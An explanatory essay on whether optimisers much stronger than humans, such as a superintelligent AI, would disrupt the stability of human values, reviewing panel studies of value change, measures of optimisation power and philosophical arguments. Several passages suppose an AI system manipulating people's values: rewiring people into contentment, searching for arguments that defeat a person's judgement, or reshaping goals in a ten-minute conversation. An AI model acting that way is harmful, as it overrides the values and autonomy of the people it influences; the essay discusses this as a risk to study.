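# Would optimisation processes much stronger than humans disrupt the stability of human values?

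## What the question asks

Human values are what people broadly and lastingly care about for its own sake, such as their children's welfare, freedom, pleasure and a good reputation among their peers. Psychologists count values among the more stable parts of a personality, and many people expect them to keep changing slowly and within limits. One argument in the literature on artificial intelligence (AI) is that values may look stable only because nothing much better than humans at steering outcomes is acting on them. A very capable AI system, for example, might change what people care about quickly and by a lot, perhaps without anyone intending it.

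A short version of the claim appears in a comment on *Values weren't complex once*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues that human values grew complicated as people met their basic needs. Once food is plentiful, the drive for food shifts to ever finer distinctions of flavour, and which ones people end up caring about depends largely on noise. The commenter disagreed, arguing that evolution stumbled on a set of instincts that make humans plan, that this planning has not changed much since, and that hunter-gatherers like happiness, meaning and validation just as other people do. The commenter granted that some futuristic scenarios could seriously disrupt this picture, but did not think disruption was the default, "particularly if there aren't any optimization processes much stronger than humans running around".

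That sentence gives a condition under which disruption is unlikely, but it implies nothing about what happens when the condition fails. Values could be just as safe with strong optimisers as without them, for instance if people built the optimisers to leave values alone. The claim that strong optimisation would disrupt values therefore needs a separate argument, and its main terms need to be defined first.

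### Beliefs, preferences and values

Suppose a woman named Maria rides the bus across town every Sunday to bring her father soup. She has beliefs about the facts, such as that the bus runs on Sundays and that her father eats badly when he is alone. She has a preference, which is a ranking of one option above another at a given time, when she would rather take the bus than the train this Sunday. She also tries to keep her Sundays free from work. Free Sundays are an instrumental value for her, meaning that she wants them because they lead to something else, in this case her father's wellbeing. If she wants his wellbeing for itself, it is one of her terminal values.

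Now suppose Maria stops visiting her father with soup. She may have learned from a doctor that the salt was harming him, in which case a belief changed. She may have come to prefer telephoning. Or she may have stopped caring whether he is well. Only the last is a change in her values, but an observer who saw only that she no longer took the bus could not tell it from the other two. The same problem affects any attempt to infer a change in values from what people buy, watch or click.

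Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people they serve want, often blurs these distinctions by treating values as if they were preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this practice in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that people construct preferences from their reasons and values in a particular context, so a ranking of options is a product of what someone cares about and a poor substitute for it. This matters for stability because if values were simply preferences, every change of taste would be a change of values, and the question would have an easy and uninteresting answer.

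*Values weren't complex once* expresses doubt that anyone can clearly separate preferences from moral values, given how many value systems people have preferred over time. That doubt has some force in borderline cases, such as devotion to a football club. It has less force against the distinction drawn here, because "values" covers more than morality. Pleasure and achievement count if people care about them for their own sake and continue to do so.

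The opposite mistake is to define terminal values as whatever a person would never wish to lose or alter. Every observed change would then count as a change in instrumental values, and terminal values would be stable by definition.

Values also differ from personality traits, which are tendencies to behave, think or feel in a certain way. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) describes values as broad motivational goals. Someone can value kindness and still be short-tempered.

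### Four things "stable" can mean

In the most direct sense, human values are stable if each person keeps the same order of priorities. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and asked how important nine broad values were to them, including security, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and hedonism. For each person, they correlated the order of the nine values in 2008 with the order in 2020. A score of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.61, which they describe as quite stable, though a quarter of the people scored below 0.47. Some of a person's values may also be more stable than others. Lake and colleagues surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the values people ranked as more important tended to be more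 stable.

A population's values can be stable in a different sense if their average stays the same. This can happen even when individuals change a lot, for example if half a town comes to care more about tradition and the other half less. The average can also shift without anyone changing their values, as older people die and younger people who care about other things replace them. The Dutch data are consistent with this, since Millennials, the youngest generation in the panel, gave hedonism more weight than any other generation did.

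Psychologists also report rank order among people, a statistic that is easy to mistake for either of these. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates the difference with two imaginary people, Jack and Jane. Rank order concerns whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, rather than whether he always values tradition more than benevolence, which is a matter of his own priorities. In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues found an average rank-order correlation of 0.44 over the twelve years. Even a correlation of 1 would be compatible with a large change in values if everyone's values moved together, as they might if a force acted on a whole society at once.

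Over many generations, "stable" usually has the looser meaning that values drift but stay within bounds. Whether history supports this depends heavily on how finely one describes values. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* points to medieval European peasants, who might be horrified by modern irreligiosity and gender equality, and concludes that values have changed significantly even in recent centuries. The LessWrong commenter looked at hunter-gatherers and saw people who want much the same things as anyone else. Both can be right, because the first is comparing moral judgements about how to live and the second is comparing broad human aims. A claim that change is bounded therefore means very little unless it comes with a description of the bounds.

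In the last sense, values are stable if a person would still approve of them after getting good information and thinking carefully, which philosophers call reflective endorsement. Suppose Maria thinks for a year about what she owes to whom and decides to spend more Sundays with her children. Her priorities have changed, but few people would call her values disrupted. Many people would call them disrupted if the same change happened because a chain of shops had spent a year influencing her to free up her Sundays. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a contribution to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, builds on this contrast. It treats values as malleable, distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and says AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. On this view, a society could go badly wrong even if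 its priorities and average values never changed.

### Optimisation and how to measure it

An optimisation process is anything that reliably pushes the world towards a small set of outcomes. Examples include a person with a plan, a market, natural selection and the training procedure that produces an AI model. The process need not have a mind, or be good or wise. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) prefer the term "optimization power" to "intelligence" because people associate intelligence with pleasant traits such as modesty and honesty, which a machine that is superb at making paperclips may lack.

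The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on the strength of such a process. The recipe of Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts by ranking all possible outcomes by how well they suit the process. One then counts the outcomes that are at least as good, by that ranking, as the one that came about, and divides by the total. The smaller the share, the smaller the target that the process has hit. A logarithm turns the share into bits:

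optimisation in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose Maria's Sundays could go in 1,024 equally likely ways from now on, and the chain of shops likes one of them best. If that one happens, the chain has hit a target of one in 1,024. That is 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is ten 2s multiplied together. If her Sundays only land among the chain's four favourites, the target is 4 in 1,024, or one in 256, which is 8 bits. Each further bit halves the target, so a one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40.

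The word "reliably" matters in the definition because an improbable outcome alone does not show optimisation. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has odds of about one in a billion, even though nobody controls how the coin lands. Bits count as evidence of optimisation only if one can say what the process favours and use that to predict the outcome.

Real outcomes are seldom equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, replaces the simple count with a default probability, which is the chance of a result at least this good if the process had not acted. If Maria was already as likely as not to spend her Sundays shopping, the measure credits the chain with only one bit for getting her there. A commenter on the review objected that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert,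 and we have to know that before we can say how much steering it took to get one. The word "default" is similarly unclear in the LessWrong comment about values, where it could mean the most likely course of events or the course events would take if nobody intervened.

The measure also leaves out time, which matters when comparing very different processes. Commenting on a reposting of Yudkowsky's essay by MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader named Richard Kennaway asked whether the right quantity was a rate, in bits per second. He then noted that the rate rises with clock speed, yet running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent. Still, speed matters at least as much as the total number of bits in judging whether a society would have time to notice a change in its values and respond.

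A commenter on the original essay asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. This is a fair objection to a definition of intelligence, but it hardly matters here, since a campaign that changes what people care about has done so whether it relied on cleverness or money.

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody will be able to calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems. No one can say, for example, how many bits of optimisation an advertising campaign exerts on a country's values. The measure is useful mainly because it gives "stronger" a definite meaning. A stronger optimiser can reliably hit a smaller target than a weaker one.

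### From one persuader to a superintelligence

A friend who tries to persuade Maria to give up her Sunday visits is an optimiser of modest strength. He knows her well and can plan what to say. But he has only a few attempts, he is about as clever as she is, and she can argue back or change the subject.

An advertising industry has far more attempts, since it can try many messages on many people and keep the ones that sell. But its goal is to sell, and the easiest way to do that is often to appeal to values people already hold. It is easier to convince Maria that a certain brand of soup shows her father she loves him than to change whether she loves him. Some values may still change as a by-product.

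Natural selection has no plan. Random mutations arise, some of their carriers leave more descendants, and over thousands of generations this shaped the instincts from which human values grew. *Values weren't complex once* notes that humans carry out the adaptations evolution gave them and do not pursue genetic fitness as such, which is why they happily use birth control. A process can therefore shape values deeply while selecting for something else, although natural selection needed an enormous amount of time to do so.

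From here on, a "strong optimiser" means one that finds far more effective ways to reach its target than humans can. The usual example is a superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. It could plan as the friend does and reach as many people as the industry does, without waiting for generations to pass. Its effect on values would depend on its target. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine whose goal is to satisfy human desires as fully as possible. Building a world that suits everyone is hard, partly because people's desires conflict. The machine could likely satisfy desires more fully by rewiring people to be completely content lying quietly on the ground. This is a thought experiment about one badly chosen goal, so it cannot show that a superintelligence would behave this way.

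As of October 2026, no AI system is a superintelligence in this sense. The strongest systems outperform most specialists at some bounded tasks, especially in mathematics and programming, but people still choose the aims of long projects and check much of the work. Skill at these tasks does not directly give a system power over human values, because solving a hard equation is a different task from changing what someone cares about.

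## How stable human values have been so far

Researchers have measured the stability of values over intervals from a few days to about forty years, and historical evidence covers centuries. Most adults keep roughly the same priorities over a few years, but whole societies have reversed their view of who matters morally over a few generations. Much of the disagreement about how stable values are comes from looking at different intervals.

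### Weeks

The shortest studies mostly measure how noisy people's answers are. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they drank before falling ill. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of them came back twice in every session, in shuffled order. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

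For each repeated case, the researchers took a person's more frequent answer and measured how often they departed from it. Someone who always answered the same way would score 0%, and the maximum is 50%. The average scores for the six cases ranged from about 6% to 20%.

People were less consistent on the hard cases, where several considerations favoured each patient. We would expect this if their values were steady and the cases were close. A person who cares about both dependent children and time on the waiting list can pick one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday without caring any less about either consideration.

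Close calls may not explain every changed answer. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models matched, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Some people gave more weight over time to the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought, and Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot show which. So even in a controlled experiment that repeats the same question up to ten times, it is hard to tell whether someone's values have changed or only their answers.

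### Years

Most long-term research uses a list of ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up. They fall into four groups:

- self-transcendence: benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature
- self-enhancement: achievement and power
- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition

The Dutch panel described earlier covered all of these except tradition.

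Rank-order correlations show whether people keep their places relative to one another, and they are easier to interpret side by side. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) collects several from earlier studies. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) adds figures for 270 people who were in their twenties when the study began.

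| Time between surveys | Average correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.75 | Smallenbroek and Stanciu |
| One to two years | 0.56 | Smallenbroek and Stanciu |
| One to three years | 0.53 | Leijen and colleagues |
| Four years (young adults) | 0.69, then 0.77 | Vecchione and colleagues |
| Twelve years | 0.44 | Leijen and colleagues |

The samples and questionnaires differ, which probably explains why the young adults look more stable over four years than other groups do over two. The six-week figure is the most useful for interpreting the others, because few people can have changed what they fundamentally care about in that time. Most of the gap between 0.75 and a perfect 1 is therefore likely to be noise, such as a careless answer or a bad day.

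The Dutch figures also suggest that noise and passing moods account for most of the apparent change. The correlation between people's values in 2008 and in 2020 was 0.44. If the correlation of 0.53 between neighbouring surveys had reflected real and lasting change, the changes would have accumulated over the six gaps between surveys, and the correlation over the whole period would have been about 0.53 to the sixth power, or 0.02, which is almost no relationship. If noise lowers both observed correlations by about the same factor, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 cancels it out. The result is high, at 0.83, and is a rough estimate of how well people kept their relative positions over the additional ten years or so.

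Young people's values change more than this average suggests. When Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020, the average correlation was 0.64 among Baby Boomers but only 0.48 among Millennials. The Millennials came to care more about security and self-direction, and less about stimulation and power.

Two German panels show a similar pattern over longer periods. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used 18 years of data on 1,209 highly educated people from the peace movement and 26 years of data on 19,566 people from the general population. All the values measured kept changing up to about age 40. As people got older, they cared more about other people and about order and tradition, and less about success and status.

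These studies contradict the older view among psychologists that values settle in early adulthood and then stay the same. The changes are gradual and fairly predictable, and they slow down with age. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between young and old comes from ageing and how much from being born at different times. Leijen and colleagues found a role for both. Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalysed the same Dutch panel and found few differences between generations. Their sample of 10,860 people included some who had missed surveys, because those who answered every one might have been unusually conscientious.

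### Lasting change or passing change

Some changes in people's survey answers last, while others disappear by the next survey. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) distinguished these two kinds of change by comparing two simple models of how adults answer survey questions. In the active updating model, people revise their previous answer in response to experience, and the revision lasts. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed tendency formed early in life. Events can push them away from it for a while, but they drift back.

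Suppose a survey asks Maria every two years how much she trusts strangers, on a scale from 0 to 10. She answers 4 the first time and 8 the second. If she has updated, the best guess for her third answer is 8, and the original 4 no longer matters. If she has a settled disposition, then the 4 and the 8 are equally good clues to it, and the best guess is the average, 6. Kiley and Vaisey turned this into an equation:

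expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. The key quantity is φ (phi), the share of the predictive weight that falls on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means both answers are equally informative, as the settled dispositions model predicts. A φ near 1 means nearly all the weight falls on the more recent answer, which points to lasting change.

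They estimated φ for 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults that interviewed the same people three times over four years. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most of the rest showed only weak signs. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), a follow-up, used a different statistical method and treated the survey's three panels separately, giving 536 sets of data. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them, the active updating model fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

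Answers to only three questions showed evidence of updating in all three panels, those on reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun in the home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun someone buys stays in the house until they get rid of it. Views on civil liberties, gender and social trust were among the most settled.

Most of these questions are about attitudes and habits, so they bear on values only indirectly. Like rank-order correlations, the test in the 2020 paper also misses changes that move everyone's answers in the same direction. Kiley and Vaisey note that the constant α absorbs such changes, so they don't show up in φ. The later method allows for shifts in the average, and Vaisey and Kiley found that a model with no lasting change in individuals and no shift in the average fit 83% of the data sets acceptably. So it seems that nothing was moving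 the whole population on most of these attitudes between 2006 and 2014.

Other sociologists thought this picture too static. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) finds strong support for the view that adults change persistently over their lives, partly depending on their earlier experiences. It also finds that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the two camps had failed to address each other's claims because they were testing whether people change and not by how much. Across 609 survey questions in five countries, it finds that change within people is common but generally small. This seems a fair resolution, and it means the same data can support both "adults' values change" and "adults' values are stable".

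### Decades

A country's average values can change a lot over a few decades. The World Values Survey has interviewed people around the world in waves since 1981. *World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises an analysis of 40 of the survey's questions, using answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. Countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, although many scholars had expected globalisation to bring them closer together.

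The countries diverged most over how much freedom individuals should have from the group. The spread between national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141% between the first wave and the last. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. On the questions where countries diverged most, the averages for Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved steadily towards tolerance, while those for Asia and Africa stayed roughly the same.

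These are judgements about particular practices, and they can shift while people's broader priorities stay much the same. An Australian parent may have stopped valuing obedience without caring any less about her children. Still, the changes are large for forty years, and they need to be reconciled with the finding that individual adults' values barely change.

Much of the answer is that younger adults replace older ones. In a town where everyone lives for sixty years after coming of age, half of the adults are new after thirty years. If 60% of the original adults supported a law and only 10% of the newcomers do, support falls from 60% to 35% without anyone changing their mind. Kiley and Vaisey think most cultural change in the United States happens this way. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the survey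 dropped the question.

A population's values can change because adults change their minds, as well as through generational replacement. Gay rights was one of the few subjects on which Kiley and Vaisey expected and found lasting change among adults. In the same years, prominent politicians in both American parties were changing their public positions on it. Adults' views can therefore shift fairly quickly when the positions of public figures shift, though the survey data do not show which caused which.

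### Centuries

The abolition of slavery is probably the clearest well-documented case of a large moral change. The philosopher Danaher points out in *Axiological Futurism* that, for a very long time, most societies held that some adults, including slaves and women, were morally inferior to others. Some people always disputed this, but it was the accepted view and shaped daily life. That view changed over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

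The legal part of the change took about a hundred years in the Atlantic world. In 1787, campaigners in London founded a society against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the British Empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war, and Brazil did so in 1888. Today no government openly defends slavery, although forced labour continues.

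It is harder to say how deeply people's values changed, since nobody surveyed them. Revolts, wars and economic interests can change laws while many people go on thinking as before. Danaher also observes that people can stay committed to the same abstract value, such as justice, while their idea of what it requires changes. On that reading, abolitionists took a value their opponents already held and applied it to more people.

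Describing the change in attitudes to slavery as only a change of belief would understate it. Someone who comes to care about the suffering of enslaved people, after being indifferent to it, wants something for its own sake that he did not want before. False beliefs about enslaved people also played a part, and correcting a false belief is not in itself a change of values.

People brought about abolition by human means alone, including pamphlets, petitions, sermons, uprisings and armies, so values can change enormously without any strong optimiser. Nearly everyone now approves of the result, which makes abolition a poor example of values being disrupted. It is better evidence that slow change in each person can add up to a very large change in a few generations.

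### What holds values in place

Part of the explanation for this stability is biological. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen traces values back to natural selection. Animals that could identify poisonous berries only by eating them would leave few descendants. Animals that spat out bitter things did better, because their dislike of bitterness kept them from swallowing poison. On this account, every member of a species inherits basic likes and aversions that stand in for natural selection.

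A shared genetic inheritance would explain why people everywhere avoid pain, want company and care for their children. It cannot explain why Australians and Pakistanis have come to disagree more about obedience. Nor can it explain the turn against slavery between 1787 and 1888, because human genes hardly changed in that time. Biology may set wide limits on what humans can care about, but a great deal of moral change has evidently happened within those limits.

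Within those bounds, people acquire most of their particular priorities early. Children first take on the values of those around them, and adolescents sort out which ones they will keep. The panel data fit this, since values change most in young people and more slowly with age. Adults' values can still change after a big enough disruption. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that researchers have found shifts in values after events such as migration, having children, terrorist attacks and the 2008 financial crisis.

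Other people also help keep a person's values stable. Someone who goes to church every week has friends there who would notice if she stopped. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in social behaviour, such as joining a church or a political party, were more likely to last than changes in private opinion. They suggest that groups and institutions sustain a change in a way that a person's own wish for consistency does not. A congregation can therefore make a convert's change of values last, as well as keeping existing members' values steady.

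Finally, people resist attempts to influence them. Some of the best evidence comes from American elections, where campaigns spend heavily on persuasion and researchers can compare voters a campaign contacted with similar voters it didn't. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 such experiments, and its best estimate was that contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose. Contact did sometimes persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters. It also worked long before the election, but that effect wore off.

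Voters are hard to persuade in a general election because most already have a party and hear from both sides. The experiments also measured votes, which are preferences in the sense used here, not values. But if votes are this hard to change, the values behind them are probably even harder to change with the same methods.

Captors can apply much more pressure than campaigns can. During the Korean War, Chinese forces put American prisoners through months of compulsory political lessons and rewarded those who cooperated. When the war ended, 21 Americans refused to go home and about 4,400 returned, so by that measure the programme won over about one prisoner in two hundred. Most of the 21 later came back to the United States.

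The number of prisoners who refused to go home is a poor guide to how many changed their views a little. A prisoner could have absorbed a good deal of communist teaching and still wanted to see his family, and some of those who stayed may have feared punishment for collaborating. But the number does suggest that the captors could rarely replace a grown man's loyalties, even when they controlled his food, company and information.

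### Would values drift without new technology?

Resistance of this kind slows change, but slow changes could still eventually add up to a very large change in human values. This possibility came up in an online exchange with Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. He had argued that people worried about humanity "losing control" of its future should say more precisely what they mean, because no generation has ever really chosen the future. For instance, nobody decided that farming would replace foraging.

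Another participant asked Garfinkel whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without further technological development. The participant doubted it, and felt that human values 150,000 years ago and today were not all that different on some more absolute scale. "Certainly not arbitrarily far," Garfinkel replied. He added that new technology had changed the world much more than random drift in values had. He thought values had changed too, but to a significant degree because of technological and economic change.

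A third participant offered a counterexample. People in India have been vegetarian at much higher rates than people in China for centuries, and the gap remains even between India and southern China, where the climate and crops are more alike. Garfinkel accepted that near-random cultural differences can be important and lasting, as with the division between Christian Europe and the Muslim Middle East. The average society in 1000 AD was very different from the average society in 10,000 BC, and he roughly estimated that the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change.

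He offered that estimate as a judgement, and nobody can check it. The World Values Survey gives it some indirect support. Over the past forty years, countries with similar income per person have tended to hold similar values. Of the factors researchers tested, including inequality, democracy and globalisation, only income predicted how much a country's values differed from the rest of the world's. This correlation cannot show that wealth changed the values. The abolition of slavery is also inconclusive evidence. It coincided with the Industrial Revolution, but Britain ended slavery in colonies where plantations still depended on it.

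If Garfinkel is right, the limits on past drift are less reassuring than they seem. His "certainly not" was about a hypothetical world in which technology stands still. He thinks that technology has actually been the larger cause of change, and that the results of the AI revolution could be much worse by our present values than the results of farming were by the values of hunter-gatherers. He also pointed out that random drift might come to matter more by comparison if competition between societies weakened. The participant who had asked the original question agreed that drifting values had not driven long-run change so far, but expected them to do so as people gained more power to shape their surroundings.

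### What the record cannot show

All of this evidence comes from a world without strong optimisers. The American panels ended in 2014, the Dutch one in 2020 and the World Values Survey data in 2022, so almost all of the data is also from before large numbers of people began talking to AI systems every day. The advertisers, politicians, preachers and relatives who tried to influence people in the Dutch panel mostly wanted something narrower than to rearrange their priorities, and often pushed them in different directions.

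Under these conditions, values that are hard to change and values that have never been under enough pressure to change would produce much the same survey results. Studies of deliberate influence show that campaigns and captors usually fail to change people's values, but all of these persuaders were human and knew little about which approach would work on a particular person. They may have failed because adult values are close to fixed, or because they were not very good at persuasion. No experiment has tested optimisers stronger than humans, so there is no measured trend from which to predict their effect.

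The same gap in the evidence counts against confident predictions of disruption. Human biology, or people's tendency to drift back to a settled disposition, might set limits that hold against almost any amount of skill in an optimiser. Going further requires knowing which of the things that have kept values stable would still work against a much more capable process, and the survey data cannot be used to determine that.

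## Why stability might depend on the absence of strong optimisers

Surveys cannot distinguish values that are hard to change from values that nobody has been good at changing. One argument builds on this gap:

1. Human values stay put because the means of changing them are weak.
2. That weakness is a fact about the influences people have met so far, and not about the values.
3. A strong optimiser could find much stronger means.
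4. Past stability is therefore poor evidence about a world that contains a strong optimiser.

This conclusion is about evidence, so someone can accept it without expecting disruption. They lose one reason to be confident that human values will stay stable, which leaves them uncertain. To predict disruption, they would also have to show that changing people's values would help the optimiser reach its target or be a side effect of pursuing it, and that nothing would prevent the change.

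### How weak the means have been

The failure of election campaigns to persuade voters, and of Chinese captors to convert their prisoners, is evidence that existing means of changing people's values are weak. That claim looks less convincing over generations, because small influences on the young add up as they replace the old, as the turn against slavery showed.

A strong optimiser could not use persuasion to make one generation replace another faster, since people would live as long as before. But it might control the direction in which values change far more reliably than the abolitionists did.

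The claim also leaves out the forces that hold values in place, such as the friends in a congregation who help to keep a churchgoer's faith steady. She is surrounded by strong influences that happen to favour the values she has. It would be more accurate to say that the means of changing values are weak compared with the forces that preserve them. An optimiser could then weaken her faith either with a better argument against it or by drawing her friends away, for example by finding them good jobs in other cities.

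### Where the limit lies

According to the argument's second step, persuasion fails only because of flaws in the message, never because the values it was meant to change are resistant. Taken literally, this is too strong, because human biology makes some values much easier to instil than others. For example, no campaign is likely to make people want toothache for its own sake.

The argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody knows how much influence human values could withstand. A bridge that has only carried bicycles may be strong enough for lorries, but we can learn very little about that from the bicycles.

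Physical changes in the brain can remove even deep, long-held values, which is some evidence that adult values have no absolute protection. One form of frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the front and sides of the brain, can leave a devoted parent indifferent to her children within a few years. But the disease destroys concern without redirecting it towards anything in particular, and it does not show that words could also remove values.

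The usual argument that words might disrupt human values is a comparison with machine learning. An image classifier can be right about nearly every ordinary photograph and still label a school bus an ostrich after a change too small for a person to see. Researchers find these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, by searching for them. In an online discussion of AI safety, one participant argued that human value judgements probably have a similar flaw: they make sense in a small range of familiar situations but may be more or less random elsewhere. An AI system sincerely trying to work out what people most want could then end up searching for situations in which their judgement fails.

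Another participant thought the comparison was weaker than it seemed. People can reason slowly about a situation as well as react to it, and they have used reasoning successfully in environments very unlike the ones they evolved in. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle correctly. The reply was that intuition and reasoning do check each other, but both can be wrong in the same direction, and that in cults some people may have exploited this in others.

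Humans have reasoned successfully in new environments, which is a good reason to doubt that their values are as brittle as an image classifier. It is weaker evidence that those values would stay stable around strong optimisers. A strong optimiser could search for the argument that would defeat a particular person's judgement, and humans faced no such search when they adapted to cities and aeroplanes.

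### A ten-minute conversation

Our rules about influence also seem to depend on influence being weak. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, noted that hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them, while most people object to brainwashing others until they obey any order and betray their old ideals. He then asked what we should think if such a conversation were also brainwashing.

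No human can talk to most people for ten minutes and give them whatever goals he likes. Armstrong suggests that an AI system might be able to. His reasons are that people have fallen in love in less than ten minutes, and that nobody knows how hard such a change is "in some absolute sense".

Falling in love can quickly make a stranger matter a great deal, which shows that human concerns can change fast. But Armstrong's scenario requires a change that is both reliable and sweeping. Nobody can make a particular person fall in love with a particular stranger on demand, and most people who fall in love keep the rest of their ideals.

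Armstrong's conclusion about norms does not depend on whether the scenario is likely. People judge a conversation mainly by its form, such as whether it was polite, involved threats or let them walk away. This works because, between humans, a polite conversation that is free of threats and easy to leave seldom does anything drastic. People who say that ten minutes of talk is fine may approve of talk as such, or they may be relying on the fact that talk has never been able to do much. Armstrong warns that an AI system that goes by the preferences people state, or reveal through their choices, would have trouble telling these two reasons apart.

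Many countries give customers a few days to cancel a contract they signed with a door-to-door salesman, because a good salesman can persuade people to sign contracts they regret by the next morning. The rule works because the visit doesn't change the buyer's values, so once the salesman has left, she can see that she didn't want what she bought. If the conversation had changed her values, she would not regret the purchase and so would have no reason to cancel. We also couldn't use her satisfaction with the result to judge whether the conversation had harmed her.

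### Values as whatever stays put

A more radical version of the argument is that human values were never especially stable. In the comments on an online essay about how people come to have values, a critic wrote that humans are simply limited, and that we call whatever parts of us happen to be stable within those limits "our human values". If people could modify themselves freely and become much more intelligent, different parts would be stable, and these would probably include little of what we value now.

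That criticism applies to the definition of values used here, under which something is a value only if people's concern for it lasts. Suppose Maria loses interest in pottery after a year but cares about her father for decades. We call her concern for him a value and pottery a passing interest. If a cheap treatment could remove either one in an afternoon, neither would be sure to last, and the definition would no longer distinguish them.

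The critic is right that what counts as lasting depends on circumstances, and this makes stability harder to define across a large change in human powers. But it gives us no reason to be indifferent to the change. If Maria took the treatment and stopped caring about her father, he would no longer get his soup, whatever we called the thing she had lost.

The essay's author replied with a thought experiment in which he has a range of pills that would each give him a different set of values, and he understands what each one would do. He asked whether the critic really expected him to pick a pill that would leave him with values almost completely opposed to his current ones.

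He presumably would not, because he would judge the pills by the values he has now. If Maria considers a pill that would end her concern for her father, she can foresee that he will eat badly and that she won't mind. She minds a great deal now, so she refuses. Nearly any terminal value gives its holder a similar reason to keep it. This is the strongest reply to the argument so far, because the protection does not depend on influences being weak. Maria would refuse the bad pills more reliably if she understood the pills better.

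The critic conceded that self-modification had been the wrong angle and offered contraception as an example instead. People's aims once included both enjoying sex and having children. Contraception let them have the enjoyment alone, and most people now see this as faithful to what they valued all along. The critic suggested that a survey taken before contraception existed would have produced much more mixed answers. On this view, people keep some of what they cared about and decide afterwards that it was the part that mattered.

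The essayist did not accept the critic's account of contraception, and the two went on to disagree about how human desires form. The example is still a problem for the pill reply. People got a new option and used it for ordinary reasons, and values that had always gone together no longer did, even though nobody had offered people a choice between two sets of values.

### When people cannot refuse

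In the pill case, a person with settled values is offered a large change to those values, is told accurately what the change would do, and is free to refuse it. Refusal is much less reliable when any of these conditions is missing.

People can accept a large change in their values if it comes in small enough steps. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would make him a murderer. He accepts the same money for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%, since he would still be a pacifist and the money could save lives. On reflection, he might be willing to take five such pills and stop at 95% of his original reluctance. But after five pills he cares slightly less about avoiding murder, and is comfortable going down to 90%. If every later version of him is willing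 to lose another five points, he ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi, an outcome the original Gandhi would have refused at any price.

The essay's remedy is for Gandhi to commit himself in advance, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills. This may work when someone can count the pills. Committing in advance is much harder if the steps are thousands of small recommendations, none of which looks like a decision about values.

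A person may also fail to notice that she is being offered a change to her values. Someone who goes into Armstrong's conversation expecting a chat has no reason to ask whether she wants what it will do to her. The same is true when the change comes with something she wants. Maria might accept a well-paid job that takes up her Sundays, meet colleagues who think little of family duties, and come to agree with them. Her concern for her father would have led her to refuse a pill with this effect, but she didn't notice that the job could have the same effect.

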